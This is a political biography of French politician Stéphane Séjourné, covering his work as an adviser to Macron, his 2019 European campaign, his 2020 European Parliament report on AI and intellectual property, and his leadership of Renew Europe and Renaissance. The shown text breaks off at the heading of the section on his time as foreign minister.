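# Stéphane Séjourné: a political biography

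## Adviser to Macron and election to the European Parliament, to 2019

Stéphane Séjourné (born 26 March 1985) is a French politician who has been Executive Vice-President of the European Commission for Prosperity and Industrial Strategy since 1 December 2024. In that post he runs the Commission's industry and single-market portfolio and coordinates the work of several other commissioners. His term lasts until 2029, according to his official Commission profile, *Stéphane Séjourné*. He belongs to Renaissance, the centrist party Emmanuel Macron founded in 2016 as En Marche. The party later became La République en marche (LREM) and took its present name in September 2022. Séjourné advised Macron at the economy ministry and then at the presidency. He sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024, where he drafted a report on artificial intelligence and intellectual property and later led the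 liberal group. He was French foreign minister for eight months in 2024.

Three institutions make European Union law. The Commission, with one member from each of the 27 states, has the near-exclusive right to propose it. The Parliament, which voters elect every five years, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, then amend the proposal, and in most fields it becomes law only if both approve the same text. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit by political family, not by country. Each family forms a group, which in 2019 needed at least 25 members from at least a quarter of the member states. The Parliament divides committee posts, the drafting of reports, speaking time, staff and money among the groups roughly by size, so a national party without a group, or in a small one, has little to bargain with. That problem shaped the campaign Séjourné ran in 2019.

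### Education and early politics

The son of a France Télécom employee, Séjourné grew up in the Yvelines, west of Paris, and then in Mexico, Madrid and Buenos Aires, where he finished school at the French lycée. He was there when Argentina's currency crisis broke in 2001. In a Reuters interview, *Macron's strategist says goal is to reshape fracturing EU politics* (31 October 2018), he traced his interest in politics to that year, when classmates from well-off Argentine families had to leave the school because their parents could no longer pay the fees. He joined the French Socialist Party in 2001, at 16, and later said he chose it because it was the only party with an international structure.

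He returned to France to study at the University of Poitiers. His first degree was in economic and social administration, and in 2011 he completed two master's degrees, in public law and European law. The European Parliament's *Stéphane Séjourné*, the CV for his 2024 confirmation hearing, lists the double master's and an Erasmus exchange at the University of Granada, where he studied international and EU law.

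Séjourné also learned to organise at Poitiers, where he was active in UNEF, the main left-wing students' union, and in the Young Socialists, the party's youth wing. In 2006 Dominique de Villepin's government created the First Employment Contract (CPE), which let employers dismiss workers under 26 during their first two years without giving a reason. Students shut down universities across the country. Séjourné took part in the blockade at Poitiers and in the occupation of premises belonging to MEDEF, the employers' federation. The government abandoned the contract that April. Macron, whom he later served, took the opposite position on labour law and in 2017 capped the damages that courts could award for unfair dismissal.

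The campaign against the CPE was a rare win for Séjourné. Table.Media's profile *The anti-Breton* (2024) describes his early political involvement as a run of defeats. He campaigned for the European Constitution, which French voters rejected in May 2005 by almost 55 per cent. He helped Ségolène Royal, the Socialist candidate who lost the 2007 presidential election to Nicolas Sarkozy. In 2011 he backed Dominique Strauss-Kahn, until Strauss-Kahn's arrest in New York ended his presidential hopes. These choices put Séjourné on the pro-European and (with Strauss-Kahn) market-friendly side of the party, where Macron later found many of his first recruits.

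From 2007 to 2009 he worked as a parliamentary assistant. The CV lists him as head of external affairs at Alliance 7, a federation of French food manufacturers' associations, in 2011 and 2012. After François Hollande's victory in 2012 he joined the staff of Jean-Paul Huchon, the Socialist president of the Île-de-France region around Paris, and stayed until 2014. By then he had spent most of his working life as an aide to elected politicians and had never held elected office.

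### At the economy ministry

Macron became economy minister in August 2014. He was a former investment banker who had never stood for election, and much of the left distrusted him. Séjourné sent him a note on how to improve his image with the left. According to Reuters, Macron replied "Very clever" and "You're hired". Séjourné started in October.

A French minister's *cabinet* is a private office, not a council of ministers. The minister picks its members, and they leave when the minister does. Each adviser covers a policy area, briefs the minister on it, conveys the minister's wishes to civil servants and negotiates on the minister's behalf. Advisers have no authority of their own, so their influence depends on how much the minister listens to them. They can still have considerable influence because there are few of them. According to an answer to a deputy published by the Assemblée nationale,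 a decree of May 2017 limits a full minister to ten advisers, plus one to monitor the implementation of reforms. Séjourné had left the ministry before the limit was introduced.

Séjourné handled relations with elected representatives, meaning deputies, senators, mayors and regional politicians. The ministry's main bill in his time there, the growth law of 2015, loosened the rules on Sunday trading, long-distance coaches and the legal professions. Enough Socialist deputies opposed it that the government forced it through without a vote, under article 49.3 of the constitution. This was a failure of parliamentary management, though a single adviser could hardly be blamed for it. The job gave Séjourné a working knowledge of which elected politicians, especially on the left, might follow Macron if he struck out on his own.

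### The founding of En Marche

The first organised support for Macron came from young Socialists, several of whom Séjourné knew from Poitiers. Sacha Houlié, a former law student there, co-founded Jeunes avec Macron ("Youth with Macron") in 2015, and Pierre Person was another of its leaders. Séjourné helped to set the group up while he was on Macron's ministerial staff. In March 2016 The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that the group described itself as independent of Macron and wanted his ideas heard before the 2017 presidential election. More than 200 people had come to the first debate of its think-tank, the "Free Left", in a start-up's office in eastern Paris. The group's money and membership may have been independent, but Séjourné's help shows that the minister's office was involved.

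Macron launched En Marche on 6 April 2016, while still in the government, and resigned that August. Séjourné helped found the movement and left the Socialist Party for it that year. *La poussée des Macronistes* (2017), an issue of the local weekly 7 à Poitiers published three months before the election, places Séjourné and his friends from Poitiers, Houlié and Person, in the party's general staff and calls all three pure products of the Poitiers law faculty's training. The French press began calling them the "bande de Poitiers", the Poitiers gang.

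The same issue of 7 à Poitiers reported that organisers claimed more than 150,000 members nationally and 650 in the Vienne, the department around Poitiers. Houlié said that two thirds had never belonged to a party. The movement had raised €4.3 million by the end of 2016, with an average gift of €60. It planned to run candidates in all 577 parliamentary constituencies and already had more than 2,000 applications. According to the local delegate, some came from long-serving politicians of left and right in Poitiers who sensed that the political mood was changing. Séjourné's new job overlapped here with his old one at the ministry, where his field had been winning over people who already held office. 7 à Poitiers also noted that the members came mainly from the better-off and the well educated.

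Macron won the presidency in May 2017, and Houlié and Person entered the National Assembly in June. In 2024, Swissinfo called Séjourné one of the strategists behind Macron's rise, which fairly describes his place in the small circle around the candidate. Particular campaign decisions are harder to attribute to him, because advisers do this work in private and good ones tend not to claim credit for it.

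### At the Élysée

Séjourné followed Macron to the Élysée Palace in May 2017 as political adviser. Like a ministerial adviser, he ran no department and could not sign official decisions, but he had access to the president. He advised on Macron's party, its deputies, its allies and coming elections. Reuters placed him among the "Macron Boys", the close-knit thirtysomethings who had helped Macron to power, and reported that allies found him cool-headed, discreet and loyal.

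The Socialist deputy Christine Pires Beaune (2019) asked the prime minister in a written question, *Effectifs du secrétariat général de l'Élysée*, whether the state published the appointment of every presidential adviser and whether all of them had to declare their interests. Her question followed the Benalla affair, in which a presidential security aide was filmed beating a May Day demonstrator. The government answered that orders in the official journal name the president's staff, and that a 2013 law requires each of them to declare assets and interests to the transparency authority, the HATVP, within two months of starting.

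Accounts of Séjourné's career disagree on whether he left the Élysée in 2018 or 2019. According to Reuters, he was still Macron's adviser at the end of October 2018, when En Marche named him director of its European campaign. In the declaration he signed in March 2024, Séjourné (2024) gave his employment by the presidency as May 2017 to January 2019. His declared pay supports these dates. He reported €99,869 gross for 2018, or about €8,300 a month, and €8,800 for 2019, which is roughly one month's salary. The government's answer to Pires Beaune also mentions an order of 11 January 2019 changing the president's staff, though it names nobody. So he took over the campaign in late October 2018 and directed it for about three months while drawing a salary from the presidency, until he left the Élysée in January 2019. Accounts that give 2018 probably assume he left when he took over the campaign.

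### The 2019 European campaign

En Marche had no MEPs because it was founded after the 2014 European election. Séjourné planned to do in the European Parliament what Macron had done in France, and break up the two blocs that had always dominated it, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). He told Reuters that he wanted to talk to the Spanish Socialists, the Spanish liberals of Ciudadanos, the German Greens and Social Democrats, and parts of Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats. He thought a new group of such people might replace the EPP as the dominant force.

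The second part of the plan was to sign no alliances before the vote. Leading liberals, among them Guy Verhofstadt of Belgium and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, had pressed Macron for one, and he had politely refused. Séjourné argued that early deals would have tied the party to forces that might prove unimportant, and that picking one partner per country would be the worst mistake. This was reasonable, because Green parties were surging in Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg and nobody was sure who would be strong by May. But the plan depended on parties that had belonged to the big groups for decades being willing to leave them after the vote, and analysts at the time thought a repeat of 2017 unlikely.

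In France, Macron presented the election as a contest between pro-European "progressives" and nationalists, which made Marine Le Pen's National Rally the opponent and the result easy to judge. The Yellow Vest protests began two and a half weeks after the interview and continued through the winter. They were initially against a fuel tax, then against Macron himself.

The party presented the first 30 names on its list in late March 2019. Nathalie Loiseau, until then minister for European affairs, headed it, and the leadership put Séjourné, the campaign director, sixth. France elects its MEPs from single national lists in a fixed order, so a place near the top of a large party's list almost guarantees a seat. Polls the previous autumn had suggested the party would win about a fifth of France's seats, some 16, and sixth place was safe on any of the forecasts. The list was called "Renaissance",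 a name the party itself took three years later.

Loiseau proved a weak candidate. In April the news site Mediapart revealed that she had stood on a far-right list in a student election in 1984, and her explanations did not help. Days before the vote, the opposition Republican Didier Quentin put a question to the prime minister in the National Assembly, *Élections européennes*, in which he said a "casting" error had obliged the prime minister and the president to throw themselves into the campaign. Quentin had a partisan motive for saying this, but Macron had given an interview to most of the regional daily press that same morning, which suggests that the list needed his help.

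France voted on 26 May 2019.

| List | Share of vote | Seats at the election | Seats after Brexit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Rally | 23.3% | 22 | 23 |
| Renaissance (LREM and allies) | 22.4% | 21 | 23 |
| Greens (EELV) | 13.5% | 12 | 13 |
| The Republicans | 8.5% | 8 | 8 |

Macron's side lost by the measure he had chosen, though by less than one percentage point, or about 208,000 votes. The list did well in other respects. It did better than the autumn polls had suggested, came within two points of Macron's own first-round score in 2017 despite the Yellow Vests, and took a large part of the centre-right electorate, whose party fell from about 21 per cent in 2014 to under 9. The National Rally's share was slightly lower than in 2014. It is difficult to say how much of this was Séjourné's doing, because the president was so heavily involved and the opposition on the right was collapsing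 anyway.

The European half of the plan mostly failed. The EPP and the S&D lost their joint majority for the first time, as Séjourné had hoped, but the EPP remained the largest group, with 182 members. The Spanish Socialists, the German Greens, and the German Christian Democrats and Social Democrats all stayed in their own groups. Macron's MEPs joined the existing liberal group, an alliance he had declined to announce beforehand, and the group dropped "liberal" from its name to become Renew Europe. It grew from just under 70 members to 108, making it the third-largest group, and the two larger groups now usually needed its votes. The French were its biggest delegation but did not get the leadership at first. Loiseau withdrew from the race in June after newspapers printed disparaging remarks she had made about future colleagues, and the post went to Dacian Cioloș, a former prime minister of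 Romania.

Séjourné took his seat on 2 July 2019, at 34. It was his first elected office. He became chair of the Parliament's delegation for relations with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc that includes Argentina, and joined the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), which deals with copyright and patents.

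## The 2020 report on artificial intelligence and intellectual property

In JURI, Séjourné drafted a report on how intellectual property law should treat artificial intelligence. Intellectual property rights are exclusive legal rights over creations and inventions, such as copyright in a song or a patent on a machine. AI complicates these rights because developers train systems on existing works, many of them under copyright, and because the systems then produce text, music, images or designs that may have no human author. The draft was mainly about who should own this output, though by 2026 most of the argument in Brussels was about the training.

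### How Parliament wrote it

Since MEPs cannot normally propose EU laws, they write own-initiative reports, in which Parliament gives its view on a subject unprompted. Once the full Parliament adopts such a report, it becomes a non-binding resolution, usually intended to influence the Commission before it drafts a law. The timing was good in 2020 because the Commission had published a white paper on AI in February and planned legislation for early 2021. Séjourné complained in the first paragraph of his draft that the Commission did not seem to have addressed intellectual property.

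JURI made Séjourné rapporteur, the member who drafts and negotiates the text, and the six other political groups each named a "shadow" to negotiate with him. According to *European Commission must address intellectual property and AI*, a note by the law firm CMS, Parliament published the draft on 24 April 2020 and JURI discussed it on 12 May. The committees for the internal market, for transport and tourism, and for culture and education each wrote an opinion, which is probably why the report also has passages on streaming services' algorithms, 5G networks and carmakers' data.

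Parltrack, a site that republishes Parliament's records, counts 312 amendments, including those to the other committees' opinions. JURI members tabled at least 141 to Séjourné's own draft. Séjourné and the shadow rapporteurs then merged what they could into compromise amendments, which the committee approved on 28 September. It adopted the whole report on 1 October by 19 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to Parliament's press release *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*.

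JURI adopted two companion reports the same day, one by Iban García del Blanco on the ethics of AI and one by Axel Voss on liability for damage caused by AI. Both were formal requests for legislation, which the Commission must give reasons for refusing. Séjourné's report was not a formal request, so it had the least legal force of the three. It was also the only one that any committee members voted against.

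The full Parliament adopted his report on 20 October by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. The adopted text omits at least one passage from the committee's version. Parliament's summary of that version mentions a growing need for biometric recognition and tracing apps against Covid-19, but the adopted text mentions neither.

### What Parliament adopted

In its 2020 resolution *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies*, the European Parliament asked for EU rules on AI to take the form of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which each state writes into its own law. It also wanted an impact assessment on the protection of intellectual property as AI develops. It opposed giving AI systems legal personality, which a system needs to own anything, partly because MEPs feared this would discourage human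 creators.

The report mostly restated existing law on patents. Nobody can patent a mathematical method or a computer program as such, but an invention that uses one for a technical purpose may qualify. The report noted that a patent applicant must describe the invention fully, which is hard when the system's reasoning is too complex to set out.

The resolution mainly concerns what AI systems produce. Where a person uses AI only as a tool, the existing rules continue to apply. For output that a system generates autonomously, the European Parliament distinguished technical creations from artistic ones and held that the technical ones should be protected, to encourage investment and give inventors and companies legal certainty. It did not explain how this protection would work, and the committee had just stated in its press release that only humans should count as inventors.

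MEPs thought that artistic works generated autonomously by AI might not qualify for copyright, because copyright requires originality and originality is tied to a natural person. They asked the Commission to support common rules in case such works did qualify. Rights should then go only to people or companies that had created the work lawfully, and only if the owners of any copyright material used had authorised it, unless an exception to copyright applied.

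Parliament's English summary omits that last clause. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains exceptions for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large numbers of works. One is for researchers, and another covers anyone with lawful access to a work, including companies, unless the owner has opted out. A developer who kept within these exceptions would need no authorisation, so the condition was much weaker than the summary suggests.

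### Two songs

Existing copyright law covers the case of a songwriter who asks an AI tool for twenty melodies, picks one, rewrites the chorus and adds lyrics. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a work has copyright if it is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects free and creative choices. *Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (Hugenholtz, Quintais and Gervais, 2020) divides the creative process into conception, execution and "redaction", meaning editing and finishing. The AI system may do most of the execution, but the songwriter made choices before and after it that are audible in the song. The songwriter is therefore the author, and the tool's developer normally has no claim. If the songwriter had kept the melody exactly as the tool produced it, the songwriter's claim to the melody would be weaker.

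If a company set up a system to generate and upload a song every hour, and nobody selected or edited anything, the songs might not qualify for copyright under Parliament's reasoning, because no person would have created them. The resolution's support for protecting technical creations would not apply, since a song is artistic. The system could not own the songs either. If lawmakers allowed copyright in them, the company could hold it, provided that it met the conditions on lawful creation and on the material used.

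Even without copyright, the company would have some protection. EU law gives the producer of a sound recording a separate right, one of the "related rights", and Hugenholtz and colleagues point out that it requires neither originality nor a human author. The company could therefore stop others from copying its audio file, though not from playing the tune themselves. In his draft, Séjourné argued that performers' rights presuppose copyright in the work they perform, so a singer who recorded the company's song might have no rights in the performance.

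### What Séjourné wanted and what others changed

Séjourné's original position was much more favourable to AI-generated works than the one Parliament adopted. The legal blog barnoldlaw's *AI and IP frameworks in the EU* (2020) reproduced his April draft, which contains the view that "certain works generated by AI can be regarded as equivalent to intellectual works". Under the draft, copyright could protect such works and would belong to whoever lawfully prepared and published them, unless the designer of the technology had reserved that use.

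He gave his reasons in the explanatory statement, the part of a report that the rapporteur writes alone and MEPs do not vote on. He conceded that the test of originality could be an obstacle, but saw a trend towards an objective test of relative novelty, under which a work need only differ from existing works. He cited *The Next Rembrandt*, a painting generated from digitised copies of 346 works by Rembrandt, as an example of art by AI. He thought people were coming to judge such creations by the result rather than the process.

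The example was poorly chosen. Hugenholtz and colleagues think existing copyright law most likely protects *The Next Rembrandt*, because people made creative choices at several stages of the project.

Parltrack also lists the amendments by member, with pages for Séjourné (*Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2015(INI)*) and for colleagues including Axel Voss, Patrick Breyer and Emmanuel Maurel. Voss, a German Christian Democrat, had steered the 2019 copyright directive through Parliament. Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, was their shadow rapporteur for the report. Several of the main changes resemble amendments that Voss or Breyer had tabled.

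| Point | Séjourné's draft, April 2020 | Resolution, October 2020 | Similar amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of EU rules on AI | No preference | Regulation, not directive | Voss |
| Assessment | By sector and type of right | Impact assessment as well | Voss |
| AI-assisted and AI-generated works | Sometimes hard to tell apart | Important to tell apart | Voss |
| Copyright in autonomous works | Possible for certain works | Doubtful, as originality is tied to a natural person | Breyer |
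| Whose consent the owner needs | The AI designer's, if reserved | That of holders of copyright in the material used, unless an exception applies | Voss, on licensing |
| Aim in international talks | Highest protection for European AI developers | Balanced protection that favours innovation | Breyer |

The resolution gives more weight to human creators than the draft, which was written with AI developers and publishers of AI output in mind. MEPs also added a recital, one of the lettered reasons that open a resolution, warning that AI could make it hard to pay creators fairly when developers use their work. Similar wording in an amendment and the resolution does not prove who secured a change, because members of different groups often table overlapping amendments and the compromises were negotiated privately.

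The passage on copyright reads like a compromise between Voss and Breyer. Voss accepted copyright for AI-generated works and wanted to add patents, with companies as possible owners. Breyer wanted to rule out copyright, arguing that authors were already badly paid and should not have to compete with a new category of protected works. The final text uses Breyer's reasoning about natural persons but changes his "shall not be eligible" to "may not be eligible", and it includes companies as possible owners, as Voss wanted. Parliament therefore questioned whether the works could have copyright and, in the same paragraph, set conditions for owning it.

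Séjourné had included a recital saying that the effort to make the EU the world leader in AI must include safeguarding its "digital and industrial sovereignty", a favourite theme of Macron's. Breyer tried to delete it but failed. Maurel, a French left-winger, wanted the text to say that the EU must regain its sovereignty, and Voss wanted to add competitiveness and innovation. The final recital includes both changes and a call for structural reform of industrial policy, and is several times as long as the original.

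Séjourné also tabled six amendments to his own draft, mostly about patents. The most specific concerned patent assertion entities, firms that make no products and buy patents to sue companies that do. He wanted the Commission to reassess its guidance on their practices. The resolution includes his general point about protecting the patent system from abuse and refers to abusive litigation, but it does not mention patent assertion entities.

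### Reception

On the day of the committee vote, Séjourné called the report a clear signal to the Commission that the EU's intellectual property framework "is not adapted to tomorrow's technologies". His group's press release, Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), included the statement and summarised the report as finding that autonomously generated works "should be eligible for protection". That summary is correct for technical creations, but for artistic works it is much closer to Séjourné's April draft than to the resolution, in which Parliament doubted that copyright could apply. At a press conference, he called on the Commission to create "an ethical and responsible model that could be exported throughout the world", as Petitjean reported for Agence Europe in *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*.

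The International Trademark Association (INTA) welcomed the report, announcing in *IP Rights and AI* (2020) that it included provisions INTA had sought on the registration and enforcement of rights. Voss had tabled amendments asking for human review wherever an office uses AI to register rights, and for the use of AI in enforcing them.

Academic lawyers were more critical. In *Authorless AI-assisted productions*, Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke objected to the category of AI-generated works. They argued that everything described as AI-generated is really AI-assisted, because people choose the training data, design the model, set its parameters and select among its outputs. They thought copyright should depend on whether any of these human contributions was original. If none was, they would call the result an "authorless AI-assisted production", and it should not have copyright.

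Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke also rejected the idea of giving copyright to the person who prepares and publishes the work. This would contradict most academic opinion and the Court of Justice, which ties originality to the author's own creative choices. A few countries, including Ireland and the United Kingdom, have a comparable rule that gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the necessary arrangements for it, but they found that rule too vague about what a person must do to qualify. The proposal they quoted comes from Séjourné's explanatory statement. He had left it unchanged there after the resolution moved away from the idea, so the criticism applies more to him than to Parliament.

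Their argument about the missing category has aged less well. Generative systems can now produce a finished song from a one-line request. A person still types the request, but it may contain very little creative choice. Their test is better suited to such cases than their terminology, because it depends on the human contribution and not on the system's autonomy.

### The Commission's answer

On 25 November 2020, five weeks after the vote, the Commission published an action plan on intellectual property and the study that Hugenholtz and colleagues had helped to write, *Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The researchers concluded that the state of AI did not justify immediate substantive changes to EU copyright law, because its concepts were flexible enough. They would support intervention for unprotected output only if no alternative, such as trade secrets or contract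 law, was available and solid economic evidence showed that the lack of protection did harm. The Commission adopted their main conclusions, and its plan described the existing framework as "broadly suitable" for AI-assisted creations and said that AI systems should not count as authors.

So the Commission agreed with Parliament about legal personality and disagreed with Séjourné's claim that the framework was out of date. Neither the plan nor the study was a response to his report. The Commission had announced the plan on 10 March 2020, according to its press release (republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles), more than six weeks before his draft appeared. The study involved case studies in several industries and two expert workshops, which the researchers could hardly have fitted into the five weeks after the vote.

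### From ownership to training data

Séjourné also sat on AIDA, the special committee on artificial intelligence that Parliament set up in 2020 under Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of his group. AIDA held hearings and made recommendations but had no power to amend legislation.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a regulation, the form the resolution had requested. That request probably came from Voss, however, and Parliament had also made it in its resolution on ethics. The proposal placed no copyright duty on AI developers. MEPs added one after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made training data a political issue. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Séjourné had no drafting role, so any influence he had on the Act came through the Renew group, which he led by then. The rapporteurs were Tudorache and the Italian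 Socialist Brando Benifei, who had tabled ten amendments to Séjourné's report in 2020.

Article 53 of the final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The 2020 resolution is a faint precedent, as MEPs suggested in it that records of the data used over an AI system's life could help to trace the use of copyright works. Séjourné's April draft had only a general request for information on the use of protected data, and there is no evidence that Article 53 drew on either text. The duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, when it sent AI developers its first requests for information.

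Parliament returned to the subject on 10 March 2026 with a second own-initiative resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which Voss drafted. It is mostly about training. MEPs held that developers had violated copyright on a wide scale, and asked for an itemised list of every protected work used. If a developer did not provide full information, they wanted courts to presume that it had used the disputed work unless it could prove otherwise. They wanted EU copyright law to apply to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer had trained it. They also asked the Commission to look for a way to pay creators for past use, and opposed letting developers buy a global licence for a flat fee.

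The 2026 resolution lists the 2020 one among the texts it builds on, which is the clearest documented link between Séjourné's report and later EU policy. But Parliament moved further from his position on the question he had cared most about. It insisted that fully AI-generated content that fails the normal tests for copyright should remain ineligible, and that such content should clearly be in the public domain, free for anyone to use.

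## Group leader, party secretary-general and foreign minister, 2021 to 2024

In October 2021, a year after the vote on his AI report, Séjourné became leader of the Renew Europe group. In September 2022 he also became secretary-general of Macron's party. He became foreign minister in January 2024, giving up the group leadership but keeping his party post.

### Leader of Renew Europe

The president of a group in the European Parliament chairs its meetings, speaks for it in the main debates and sits in the Conference of Presidents, where the group leaders settle the plenary agenda. The president cannot make members vote a particular way. National parties choose who stands for re-election, so an MEP whose group and national party disagree will usually side with the party. A group leader therefore has to bargain with the delegations inside the group and with the other leaders, trading votes for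 posts or policy.

The group leadership fell vacant because Dacian Cioloș had returned to Romanian politics after the president asked him to form a government. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch liberal who had been an MEP since 2004, was the first to stand. Séjourné had been in the Parliament for two years, and Szczepanski (2021) wrote in *Renew* that he would have to convince colleagues his candidacy was not a "French putsch". In 't Veld withdrew on 12 October because she could not unite a majority, according to Agence Europe's *Stéphane Séjourné alone in race for presidency of Renew Europe group*. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the group's German liberals, reported in *Renew Europe becomes a strong French voice* that members thought her too polarising, a worry the French delegation shared.

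Renew Europe (2021) announced Séjourné's election as its chair on 19 October. He held the post until January 2024, although the European Commission's archive describes him as chair "in 2021".

One colleague told Le Figaro that Séjourné must chair the whole group, not just its 23 French members. Séjourné promised to move to Brussels for good and to stop advising Macron. Eunews exaggerated slightly when it wrote that Macron's party now held all the group's main posts, since the Romanian Dragoş Tudorache chaired the committee on artificial intelligence.

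Séjourné made his biggest deal within three months of becoming group leader. In July 2019 the EPP and the S&D had informally agreed to split the Parliament's five-year presidency, and in January 2022 it was the EPP's turn. Its candidate was Roberta Metsola, a Maltese Christian Democrat who had repeatedly voted against texts that treated abortion as a right. Some Social Democrats wanted to keep the sitting president, David Sassoli. The EPP and the S&D together held only about 320 of the 705 seats, and the left would have needed almost all of Renew's roughly 100 votes for a majority, so both sides had reason to seek Séjourné's support.

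Agence Europe's *Social Democrats MEPs do not nominate a candidate for European Parliament presidency* reported that Séjourné set out his conditions on 14 December. Renew was to keep its committee chairs, and the group would hear only pro-European candidates. He also wanted a list of reforms for the next two years, including transnational lists, which would offer voters in every country the same candidates, and a right for the Parliament to propose laws. His own delegation did not yet support him. Bernard Guetta, one of its best-known members, opposed Metsola over abortion, and the French ended the day without a common position. That evening the S&D decided not to nominate a candidate.

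Sassoli died on 11 January. Six days later the three groups made a deal, described in Agence Europe's *Agreement by three main European Parliament groups on their common political priorities*. The deal included both of Séjourné's institutional reforms, a fund for key technologies and a promise to use the EU's power to withhold money from governments that undermine the rule of law. Women's rights, including sexual and reproductive health, came first in the text. MaltaToday's *A presidency with strings* called this a guarantee that Metsola needed to be elected. She won the next day in the first round, with 458 of the 690 votes cast.

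Renew went from one vice-presidency of the Parliament to three. Philippe Lamberts, the Greens' co-leader, said the talks had been "just about distribution of positions", according to Agence Europe's *Newly elected President of European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, wants to continue work*. Séjourné answered in the ALDE Party's *Renew Europe defines midterm agreement on European Parliament priorities* (2022) that the groups had for the first time published the priorities they had agreed. Lamberts's description was closer to what the deal delivered, because the three groups could hand out posts themselves but could not enact the reforms alone. The Parliament voted for a transnational list of 28 seats in May 2022, but the national governments never approved it, and the 2024 election was held without one. Giving the Parliament a full right to propose laws would need a change to the EU treaties.

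Séjourné could not always get Renew's members to vote together. In July 2023 the EPP moved to reject the nature restoration law, which the French Renew member Pascal Canfin championed. Enough other Renew members backed the motion that it failed by only 324 votes to 312.

#### Macron's man in Brussels

Politico used that phrase in the headline of its October 2021 profile of Séjourné. Electron Libre's *With Stéphane Séjourné, France's international policy will be conducted from the Elysée* was harsher, describing him as an MEP who waited for word from Paris on any tense issue and sometimes risked looking servile.

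The best counterexample dates from before he led the group. On 30 December 2020 Macron joined the video call at which EU leaders and Xi Jinping concluded the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment, a deal to open the Chinese market further to European companies. According to Marchal's *MEPs divided over bilateral investment agreement with Beijing*, supporters such as the Greek MEP María Spyráki thought the deal's arbitration procedures would make China keep its commitments. In February 2021 Séjourné wrote in Le Journal du Dimanche that he would not vote for the agreement until China ratified the International Labour Organization's conventions on forced labour.

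This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. He was advising Macron again at the time, and France's trade minister, Franck Riester, had already pressed Beijing on forced labour in December. Séjourné also did not have to defy anyone in a vote, because the Parliament did not expect to consider ratification before the second half of the year.

In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on several MEPs in retaliation for EU sanctions over Xinjiang. Bermingham's *EU-China investment deal on hold as MEPs vote to halt talks* reports that in May the Parliament voted by 599 to 30, with 58 abstentions, to freeze the agreement until China lifted its sanctions. In *Chinese sanctions* (2021), Renew Europe took credit for initiating the resolution. China ratified the two forced-labour conventions in August 2022, which met Séjourné's demand on paper, but the deal stayed frozen.

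### Secretary-general of Renaissance

Séjourné advised Macron for a second time in 2020 and 2021, while he was also a member of the European Parliament. The CV he gave the Parliament in 2024 lists only his first period as adviser. He stopped advising Macron when he became leader of the Renew group, but he returned to Paris politics within months.

After Macron's re-election in April 2022, Séjourné helped negotiate Ensemble, an alliance for the June legislative elections between Macron's party, François Bayrou's MoDem, Édouard Philippe's Horizons and some smaller allies. France elects its deputies in single-member constituencies over two rounds, so allies who run against each other risk eliminating each other. The talks were largely about which party would contest which of the 577 constituencies. MoDem got roughly a hundred and Horizons 58. A French party normally qualifies for public money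 by winning at least 1 per cent of the vote in 50 constituencies, so with 58 Horizons could finance itself. This helped Philippe, who had presidential ambitions of his own.

Ensemble won about 245 seats, more than any other alliance but 44 short of a majority. Macron's own party held only about 170, so it depended on its allies as well as on opposition votes. It is unclear how much of the deal was Séjourné's work, since Bayrou and Philippe could both take their demands directly to Macron.

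In September 2022 the party became Renaissance, absorbed two of the smaller allies and chose Séjourné as secretary-general. He succeeded Stanislas Guerini, who had joined the government. The secretary-general runs the headquarters, the budget and the local branches, and has a large say in choosing candidates. Macron set the political line, and Séjourné had no authority over the deputies, who had their own group and chair. His lack of control over them became obvious in December 2023, when the government accepted a much tougher immigration bill to win the votes of the right. Twenty Renaissance deputies, including Séjourné's old friend from Poitiers, Sacha Houlié, voted against it, and 17 abstained.

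#### The elections of 2024

Séjourné remained party secretary-general when he became foreign minister in January 2024. The Atlantic Council (2024) read his appointment as a sign that the presidency and the government would be heavily involved in the European election that June. The appointment also left Renaissance without a lead candidate five months before the vote, as Agence Europe noted. The party settled on Valérie Hayer, who had just succeeded him as leader of Renew and whom few French voters knew.

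The list won 14.6 per cent of the vote and 13 seats, down from 22.4 per cent in 2019 and the 23 seats it had held since Brexit. The National Rally won more than twice as many votes. Renew as a whole fell to 77 members and dropped from the third-largest group to the fifth. When Séjourné took over the group in 2021, he had said, looking ahead to the 2024 election, that his one ambition was for it to remain the leading pro-European force.

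Macron dissolved the National Assembly that evening. In the legislative elections of 30 June and 7 July, Ensemble fell to about 160 seats and finished second to an alliance of the left. Séjourné was hardly the person most responsible for the defeat, since Macron had called the election and the prime minister, Gabriel Attal, had led the campaign. But Séjourné had run the party for 21 months, and it entered the snap election with little to offer besides its ministers and sitting deputies.

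Séjourné himself stood in Hauts-de-Seine's ninth constituency, around Boulogne-Billancourt on the western edge of Paris, and kept the seat for Renaissance. It was the first election he had won as an individual candidate rather than on a list. The constitution bars ministers from sitting as deputies, but the government had resigned on 16 July and stayed on as a caretaker, and its newly elected members held that they could vote. They did so two days later, when Yaël Braun-Pivet of Renaissance won the Assembly's presidency by 13 votes, to the fury of the left. Séjourné gave up the seat for the Commission at the end of November, and Élisabeth de Maistre of the Republicans won it. Attal took over the party on 8 December.

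### Foreign minister

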